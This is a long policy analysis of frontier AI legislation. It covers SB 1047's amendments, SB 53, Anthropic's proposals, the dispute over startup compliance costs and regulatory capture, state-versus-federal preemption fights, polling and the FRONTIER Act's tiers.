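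In Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener says the amendments addressed industry leaders' core concerns and reflected the needs of the open-source community. The amendments won over few opponents. In a letter to the Assembly speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Mozilla (2024) continued to warn of serious harm to open source. The Senate vote for the amended bill was 30–9, compared with 32–1 in the spring (Tech Policy Press).

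### Anthropic's two letters

Many of the changes came from a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the committee's chair on 23 July. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature adopted all of Anthropic's amendments. It agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that large developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work.

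Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had happened. It argued that AI safety was too new for the state to know which precautions worked. The company's leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Officials with no experience of building frontier models might do worse, and could write bad practices into law.

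It proposed deterrence instead. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not control its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state would mostly enforce honesty. After one, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

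The legislature accepted much of this. It dropped the new division, the perjury provision and a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and AI services, and it made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It kept the "know your customer" rules for cloud companies and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days.

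Anthropic had suggested a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a $500 million model, the threshold would have been $50 million. That would have exempted more fine-tuners but also left more altered models without a new responsible developer.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave more of a cautious assessment than an endorsement, writing that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this".

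Amodei thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden. He particularly valued the honesty requirement, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety plan or test results. His remaining worries included the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred and the complicated relationship between the auditors and the Government Operations Agency. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he said had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

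### Did the changes weaken the bill?

Some people who wanted strong safety rules disliked the switch to deterrence. In *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, one commenter on an AI safety forum found Anthropic's sentence about the switch "particularly concerning". A single comment is weak evidence of wider opinion, but Brookings similarly concluded that restricting lawsuits before harm occurs "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

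This complaint has a sound economic basis, because bankruptcy limits what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion faces a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage to society is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million. Liability alone gives the developer no financial reason to spend $20 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution is worth the money to society. A penalty for skipping the precaution could give it one before anyone was hurt.

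Anthropic's argument doesn't resolve this problem but raises a different one, because penalties imposed before harm occurs are useful only if officials can recognize a bad precaution. The company also had an obvious interest in facing fewer such penalties.

Overall, the amendments made the bill weaker at punishing carelessness but somewhat better at exposing it. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, which earlier drafts required them to send only to the state. Rules for auditors became binding, and audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than under the June text.

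### What survived in SB 53

SB 53 went much further in the same direction, with no shutdown duty, no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no special liability for what derivative models do. It relies on published safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its disclosure requirements as an improvement on the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Winshell attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

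This law mostly avoids the open-weight objection. Meta could publish the weights of a covered model without assuring the state that every altered copy would be safe. It would have to describe the risks honestly, and should mention that users can remove the safeguards. Incident reporting would still be difficult, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers and may learn of a disaster from the news. But that is a much smaller burden than being sued over the disaster.

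SB 53 also gives the public less protection from a dangerous open-weight release. If a developer found that its model could help with a mass-casualty attack, SB 1047 would probably have prohibited it from publishing the weights. SB 53 prevents publication only if the developer's own framework rules out the release. Victims could still sue for negligence, but by then nobody could recall the weights.

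## Startups, compliance costs and regulatory capture

Much of the cost of safety plans, audits and incident reports is the same for a company with 30 employees as for one with 30,000. Critics therefore say that frontier bills burden startups. Some add that large AI companies support the bills because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. These critics are alleging regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its biggest members, gets the government to write rules that serve them.

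The objections about compliance costs and regulatory capture need different evidence. A law can hurt startups even if no large company asked for it, and large companies may lobby for a law that exempts every startup.

### The 2024 version

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the startup case against SB 1047. Both invest in young companies, so they had a direct interest in the outcome. In an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's Anjney Midha argued that the 10^26 threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the tech giants, and would hurt startups.

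The interviewer added that the bill's parameters would have made an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s a national security threat. This is wrong, because a G4 could perform only a few billion operations per second and would have needed roughly a billion years to reach 10^26 operations.

Midha's own argument is better. He points out that a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper in the long run, so more companies can afford it. But from June 2024, SB 1047's cost threshold kept the bill from covering small companies as computing got cheaper.

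Supporters replied that no startup was spending $100 million on one training run. A $2 million training budget was 2 percent of the cost threshold. Many people in the industry still thought they had narrowly escaped. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* describes an "SB 1047 Veto Party" at an AI hacker house, where one guest said, "Thank god, AI is still legal."

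The reply works for ordinary startups but less well for a few very well-funded ones. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars, and any of them could plausibly spend $100 million on a training run. These companies also matter most to the capture objection because a startup that trains frontier models competes with OpenAI, whereas one that sells a legal research app is its customer.

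### Costs for startups below the threshold

A frontier bill can affect even startups that never train a large model, because it affects their suppliers. The most serious effect would be losing open-weight models, which many startups download for free, fine-tune cheaply and run on rented chips. If legal risk had stopped Meta from publishing a model above SB 1047's threshold, those startups would have had to use an older model, a foreign one or a paid service.

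Suppose a startup spends $300,000 a year on chips to run a downloaded model, and a comparable paid service costs $900,000 a year. Losing the open model would cost the startup $600,000 a year, even though the law imposes no duties on startups like it. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because developers can publish weights without being responsible for every modified copy.

A developer can also pass some of its duties on to customers by contract, for example by requiring them to verify their users, keep logs or accept sudden suspensions. SB 1047 would have voided terms that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access, but it had no general ban on contracts that passed on duties.

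Developers could also raise prices, though probably not by much. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue spent $50 million on compliance and passed the full cost on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.5 percent. A startup that spends $1 million a year on the developer's models would pay $5,000 more. For a very small company, checking its users' identities could easily be a bigger burden.

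A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper and the industry grows. In comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California, LawAI, a legal research institute, said it expects officials will eventually be confident that some covered models don't need special attention, and will want to lift the duties on them. It also warned that legislators tend to leave out ways of updating a law unless somebody champions them, and that SB 1047's final draft had very little provision for updates.

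SB 1047's limited flexibility could have helped startups, since a state agency could have raised the compute threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so a growing company would have to wait for the legislature to raise the threshold.

### Sacks and the 10^25 line

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, revived the startup objection. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

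Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models. Sacks said smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily.

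The factor of 100 is correct for a model trained with 10^27 operations, but it overstates the threshold's distance from the frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the threshold of 10^25. Still, a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $10 million to $29 million at late-2026 prices. If coverage depended on compute alone, a fair number of startups could cross the threshold, and Sacks would have a strong case.

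Anthropic's published proposal doesn't rely on compute alone. The framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June covers a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply "only" to such companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says they would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Under this test, a startup with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model with 10^26 operations and have no duties.

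The dispute therefore depends on whether the leaked draft has the same size test. It probably does. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language. This is good evidence, but it is indirect because Cimino didn't quote the definition of a covered developer. Drafters also sometimes get a condition wrong, as they did with SB 1047's definition of a derivative.

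If a bill includes the size test, the rest of Sacks's objection depends on the word "eventually". A startup whose AI revenue triples every year from $20 million will pass $500 million in three years. But by then it will be a large company, and the bill would cover it only if it also trained models using more than 10^25 operations. Most Silicon Valley companies build products on other companies' models and would never meet both conditions.

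The alternative test of $1 billion in research spending is more of a concern for competition because it could cover a well-funded challenger with no revenue yet. SB 53's revenue test would exempt that company from the heaviest duties. There is a good safety reason to cover it, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer has no customers. But this makes the framework tougher than SB 53 on some of Anthropic's potential rivals.

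California's SB 27 also combines the two kinds of test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's limits on research computing would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations *and* spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the past year, counting both computing and staff pay. Sacks's complaint applies better to AB 1. That bill would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations, and SB 53 places light duties on frontier developers of any size.

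### How heavy the costs could be

In the remarks EconoTimes reports, Sacks gave no dollar figure for the burden on small companies. Without one, it is useful to ask how high compliance costs would have to be to keep a company out of the market.

If full compliance required 20 employees at $400,000 each, including benefits, and $2 million for outside evaluators, it would cost $10 million a year. These figures are illustrative, and the actual cost would depend on how much testing the law required. The table compares $10 million with the smallest sum at which each threshold applies.

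| Threshold | Sum at the threshold | $10 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | $100 million of computing for one model | 10% |
| SB 53, heaviest duties | $500 million in yearly revenue | 2% |
| Anthropic's framework, by research spending | $1 billion a year | 1% |
| 10^25 operations with no size test | $10 million to $29 million of computing for one model | 34% to 100% |

The last row shows why the size test matters so much. Without the test, complying could cost a startup as much as the computing for its model, while the smallest company that the law covers spends 1 or 2 percent of its revenue or research spending on compliance.

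SB 1047's 10 percent is less alarming than it looks because it applied only to the cost of computing for training. By the estimate given earlier for GPT-4, a developer's total costs can be about eight times the computing cost. At that ratio, $10 million, which is 10 percent of a $100 million computing cost, would be a little over 1 percent of the project's total cost.

If publishing basic facts about a model and being ready to report incidents cost a startup $100,000, that would be 1 percent or less of the computing cost of a training run of 10^25 operations. So AB 1 could extend these light duties from SB 53 to much smaller developers without pricing many of them out, but extending its heavy ones would be a serious barrier.

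Delays may burden a startup more than staff and audit costs do. A startup that spends $10 million a month loses $30 million if it has to delay a release by three months, and a small company can't always raise more money to cover the gap. SB 1047 had no licensing process, but a developer unsure whether it had taken "reasonable care" might still have delayed a release. Disclosure laws like SB 53 carry less of this risk.

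Size tests also create a cliff. If a company grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue and must then meet new duties that cost $10 million, it loses half of the extra revenue to compliance. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties over a year or two.

### The capture charge

Sacks made the charge most bluntly in October 2025, while still at the White House. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

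By April 2026 Sacks had softened his claim about motives. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports his view that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons. He still called the result a form of capture, because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This claim is more defensible because it can be tested without knowing Amodei's motives. It also depends on the startup-burden objection, since a law that exempts new entrants or costs them very little would do little to keep them out.

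Amodei answered similarly in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). He pointed out that many of the rules it has favored exempt companies below a certain size. But he thought both sides oversimplified the general argument about regulation and capture, and that the answer depends on what the regulation contains.

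### Who supported and opposed the bills

The largest companies have mostly not supported frontier bills, which is evidence against the claim that the bills would protect them from competitors. Meta fought SB 1047, as did trade associations whose members include large technology companies. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

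OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the theory well either. In the same week of October 2025 that Sacks attacked Anthropic, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, drew criticism for comments about groups that promote AI safety. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) says both men alleged that certain advocates were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. A company that saw safety laws as protection from competitors would have had little reason to antagonize these groups.

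The large developers have also disagreed with each other. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Google could absorb a fixed cost more easily than almost any other company, so the capture theory predicts that it would be among the strongest supporters of such rules.

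Each company had its own interests at stake. SB 1047 would have made Meta's strategy of publishing model weights legally risky. Anthropic already had a safety policy and staff to carry it out, so a law requiring the same of everyone would raise its costs less than those of a rival starting from nothing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. It said the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Supporting regulation also helps Anthropic's reputation with customers who care about safety.

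Anthropic has a commercial interest in these laws, but it lies mainly in competing with OpenAI, Google and xAI, not in shutting out startups. That interest is hard to separate from a sincere concern for safety, because a company that pays for precautions out of conviction would want its competitors to pay for them too.

A more damaging criticism comes from people who want stricter laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the leaked draft reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. For example, companies could hire evaluators who had certified themselves, and Hashim quotes a warning that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. A company writing lenient rules for itself would also be a kind of regulatory capture. Sacks thinks the bill would burden small companies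 too much. He and Hashim could both be right, because a law could require a lot of paperwork from everyone without restraining anyone, including Anthropic. The size test would spare small companies the paperwork, but it would not make the rules stricter for large ones.

### Telling capture from sincere support

A company's conduct is evidence of its motives only where a self-interested company and a sincere one would act differently. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence because it had both self-interested and sincere reasons to support the bill. The table lists some better tests.

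| Test | A company seeking capture | A sincere supporter | Anthropic's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to set the size line | Low, or no line | High enough to exempt small companies | Proposed a size test; praised SB 53's exemptions |
| Fine-tuning by other companies | Wants duties on it | Wants duties only on major changes | Suggested a higher threshold than SB 1047's |
| Enforcement against itself | Weak | Strong enough to stop a dangerous release | Mixed |
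| Limits on the leading companies' own research | Opposes them | Accepts them if they apply to rivals too | SB 27 is a direct test |

The first two rows count against Sacks's version of the charge, but they aren't conclusive, since a company gives up little by agreeing to exempt small startups it doesn't see as a threat. The charge would be more convincing if Anthropic pressed for heavy duties on challengers with less than $1 billion in research spending, or opposed raising the dollar figures as the industry grew.

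Critics have stronger evidence on enforcement. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop most penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. In June 2026 it proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. But its draft bill required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer. A company can have honest reasons to fear abuse of this power, and Cimino gave some. But the provision also protects Anthropic's revenue. The company has said it is open to changing the language.

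SB 27 is a harder test because its cap on research computing would apply only to the biggest developers. Smaller companies would be free to catch up, so a big developer that wanted protection from new competitors would have reason to oppose it. A big developer's support would therefore be strong evidence against capture, but opposition wouldn't prove bad faith, since a sincere company might think the cap was badly designed or would only help developers outside California.

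The effects of these laws on competition are easier to measure than the motives behind them. Researchers could ask companies just below and just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold how many employees work on compliance, what they pay outside evaluators and whether the law has delayed a release. They could also check whether companies near the threshold avoid crossing it, and whether investors demand better terms from startups that train their own models. If covered companies spend around 1 percent of revenue on compliance and challengers keep raising money, the law does little to shield large companies from competition, whatever Anthropic intended. If promising developers sell themselves to a larger company rather than take on the law's duties, Sacks's warning deserves much more weight.

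## Developers, politicians and the choice between state and federal rules

Some opponents of SB 1047 agreed that frontier developers should have safety duties but thought the federal government, not a state, should impose them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also preempt all state law on a subject. Where Congress has passed nothing, states are generally free to act. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in 2024, so these opponents were asking California to wait for one.

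### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly vote. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that national security is a federal matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California.

On national security, OpenAI argued in its letter that most experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work for the federal government, and that state AI safety offices would compete with federal agencies for these few specialists, leaving too few for each. It added that the federal government had already signed international declarations on AI safety and that it controls exports and foreign investment, which affect whether a company can share its models abroad.

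The point about expertise is a good one, because a state official without a security clearance can't easily judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen goes beyond what is already public. But SB 1047 made developers responsible for testing, and the state's main jobs were to receive documents and to sue. Wiener answered the same day in a press release, preserved as Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He said that testing models for catastrophic abilities "can only strengthen our national security", and he cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. "Only" is too strong, because a careless safety plan could reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers, but the bill let developers redact the published version.

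The argument against a patchwork of state laws combines two objections. The first is that developers would have to repeat the same work for each state. If 50 states each required a separate $2 million annual audit, a developer would pay $100 million a year, but if they all accepted the same audit, it would pay $2 million, so the cost depends mostly on whether states adopt the same requirements. The second is that California's legislature could set rules for people who never voted for it, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and would probably follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

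So far the states have mostly copied each other. SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all focus on large developers and rely on written safety frameworks. The pending proposals differ more. California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to large developers, while the Massachusetts proposal would have developers hire their own every four months. If both passed, a company might face two sets of evaluations of the same model.

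OpenAI supported the claim that companies would leave by quoting Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a "real risk" that they would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Wiener called this a "tired argument" that the technology industry had also made, wrongly, about the state's data privacy law. He noted that SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice made the same point in *Setting the Record Straight* and quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who did not expect a small compliance burden to drive the industry away.

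SB 1047 would have imposed the same duties on a company that moved to Texas, which is a strong reply to the worry that developers would move their headquarters. It doesn't answer the worry that they would withhold models from California. Lofgren had a real example of withholding, as Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. California has the world's fifth-largest economy by Wiener's account, so withholding a model from it would be expensive, but Meta was willing to withhold models from Europe, whose economy is larger. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after SB 53 became law, but that is only weak evidence of how developers would have responded to SB 1047, whose duties were heavier.

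Wiener also said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", which is nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety plans, the attorney general and the proposed Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to a state being in charge of them, an objection no amendment could have met. The next section covers a sharper answer from former OpenAI employees.

The letter named several federal efforts as better alternatives to SB 1047, including President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills that OpenAI supported: the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and an AI education act. Most of these efforts ended within half a year of the letter. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the executive order the same month.

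### The letters from Congress

Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, before OpenAI did. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Government Technology, they admitted it was "somewhat unusual for us, as sitting Members of Congress" to comment on a state bill.

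Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill a day later. KQED reports that she later called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" in a radio interview and said that California, as the birthplace of AI, had a responsibility to get the law right. Wiener and Pelosi's daughter Christine were both possible candidates for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied that this influenced her position, and there is no good evidence that it did. Eight colleagues who had no such contest ahead of them held the same view.

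In a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo gave the fullest account of why a state should defer to the federal government. They said they had at times defended California's right to go further than the federal government, for example on privacy and air pollution. They thought SB 1047 was different because AI has national and international reach, the federal government would have to negotiate any agreement with other countries, and the US lead over China was not guaranteed.

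Opponents of Wiener's bill also argued that it wouldn't work, because a developer could publish an open-weight model in another state and Californians could download it. But the bill's "doing business" rule would have covered a company like Meta wherever it published. The bill would have missed developers with no business in California, including many foreign ones. A federal law would likewise miss foreign developers with no business in the United States, so this objection supports treaties more than it supports leaving the matter to Congress.

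Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress hadn't passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He exaggerated, since Congress put more than $50 billion into the chip industry in 2022. But he was right about rules for how technology companies behave, because Congress had passed no general law on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality, and California had legislated on all three.

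Gandhi replied to the eight members that if they thought states shouldn't regulate frontier AI, they could write a federal law to override California's. A state law doesn't prevent Congress from acting later. At worst, it can create habits and interest groups that make a federal law harder to pass. A veto, however, would leave frontier AI without the bill's rules if Congress then did nothing.

After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, asked the members to pass the whistleblower protections they had praised in SB 1047 (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). One of the eight, Scott Peters, later helped write a federal frontier AI bill.

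### Newsom rejected the federal argument

Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he said in his veto message that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act, as long as it was based on evidence and science.

Newsom's objections were about how SB 1047 worked, so a different state bill could meet them, and he signed one a year later. Opponents therefore can't cite the veto as support for leaving frontier AI to the federal government. Lofgren tried to link the two on the day of the veto, praising it and adding that the federal government should handle the issue.

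### Who stood where

The trade groups were the most united. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto. They agreed that promoting AI safety was critical but said SB 1047 had "missed the mark entirely", and they objected to what they called unrealistic guarantees, kill switches and "industry-killing" customer checks. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) contains a second letter from NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom and others, who complained that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU's AI Act and that the planned public computing cluster had shrunk to a feasibility study.

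Researchers disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step" (quoted in Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*), while Fei-Fei Li thought it would harm the AI ecosystem. The table gives each party's position on the bill and where the party stated it.

| Party | Position on SB 1047 | First-hand source |
| --- | --- | --- |
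| OpenAI | Against; wanted federal rules | Letter to Wiener, 21 August 2024 |
| Google | Raised concerns | Letter to Wiener |
| Meta | Against | Rob Sherman's letter to Wiener, June 2024 |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Dario Amodei's letter to Newsom, 21 August 2024 |
| Elon Musk | For, calling it "a tough call" | Post on X, August 2024 |
| Trade groups | Against | Veto letters, including that of the California Chamber of Commerce |
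| Unions | For, in the case of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom |
| Researchers | Hinton and Bengio for; Li against | Statements for Wiener's office; Li's commentary in Fortune |

Musk supported the bill even though his company, xAI, was building models large enough for it to cover. He had also long called for AI regulation and was in a legal fight with OpenAI, so his motives are as hard to separate as Anthropic's.

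### The polls

Both sides said the public agreed with them. Gandhi told the House members that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. The figure matches a David Binder Research poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill. That poll asked about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks before releasing them, a description that sounds sensible and mentions no costs.

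The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll and found 28 percent in favor of the bill and 46 percent against. The pollsters told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that some people expected such rules to drive companies and jobs out of the state. No version of the bill after early June covered a startup that spent less than $100 million on training a model, and the August amendments dropped the new agency.

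Support was 49 percentage points lower when the question mentioned only costs, some of them false, than when it mentioned only the benefit. Most people had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the description they were given. The supporters' question described the bill more accurately, so their result is better evidence. It shows that voters liked the idea of mandatory safety testing, but not that they had a view on $100 million thresholds or on whether California or the federal government should set them.

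### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 the dispute moved from whether California should regulate AI to whether Congress should stop states from doing so. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. According to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*, 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

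California legislators from both parties wrote their own letter. According to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), they accepted that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable but thought states had to keep their powers until Congress passed legislation. They also doubted that the moratorium was constitutional, citing *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The Supreme Court struck down a federal law in that case that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, because the law gave orders to state legislatures and didn't regulate anyone else.

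That legal argument has merit but is far from certain. Congress can often avoid the problem by giving companies a right to be free of state rules, as it did when it deregulated the airlines. A federal law that set duties for AI developers would be easier to defend in court than a moratorium alone. The courts never had to decide, because the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

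The White House then tried to act without Congress. In November 2025 Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, described a draft executive order that would direct federal agencies to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold broadband and other grants from states that kept them. Matsui (2025) said the draft also urged the federal communications and trade regulators to treat some state safeguards as already preempted.

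In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends on lawsuits, grant conditions and how much the order deters state officials. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month despite the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

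The AI industry also funded both sides of this dispute in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national standard and opposes most state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The two groups' backers agreed in principle on federal rules but disagreed over what those rules should be and whether states could go further.

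### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The release came days after Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, describes the draft as a response to the White House's call for a federal standard.

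The draft would stop states from regulating the *development* of AI models for three years, including through laws that aren't about safety. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in return, the draft would impose reporting duties and outside audits on frontier developers and protect whistleblowers. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing, a basis in law and have it write voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

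The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act draft seven weeks later, and the same six representatives backed both. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors say they developed the bill "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework". The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as the legislative text for one part of the draft. That part deals with catastrophic risk, while the wider plan also covers the workforce, education and research.

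The sponsors changed the preemption clause. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" fits poorly with laws already in force, and a state would surely argue that the clause doesn't affect them.

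The clause has no end date, but it covers far less state law than the one in the June draft, which would have imposed a three-year freeze.

In exchange, FRONTIER sets duties that increase with the developer's size. Every tier starts from a compute threshold, and the upper two also bring back a kind of cost threshold, based on what a company and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous three years.

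| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
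| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed evaluator |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures total spending, which avoids many of the problems of pricing a single training run. It counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the company records it as an expense. But a company must meet both the spending test and the revenue test to leave the lowest tier, so one that had spent $3 billion and earned only $40 million would stay there.

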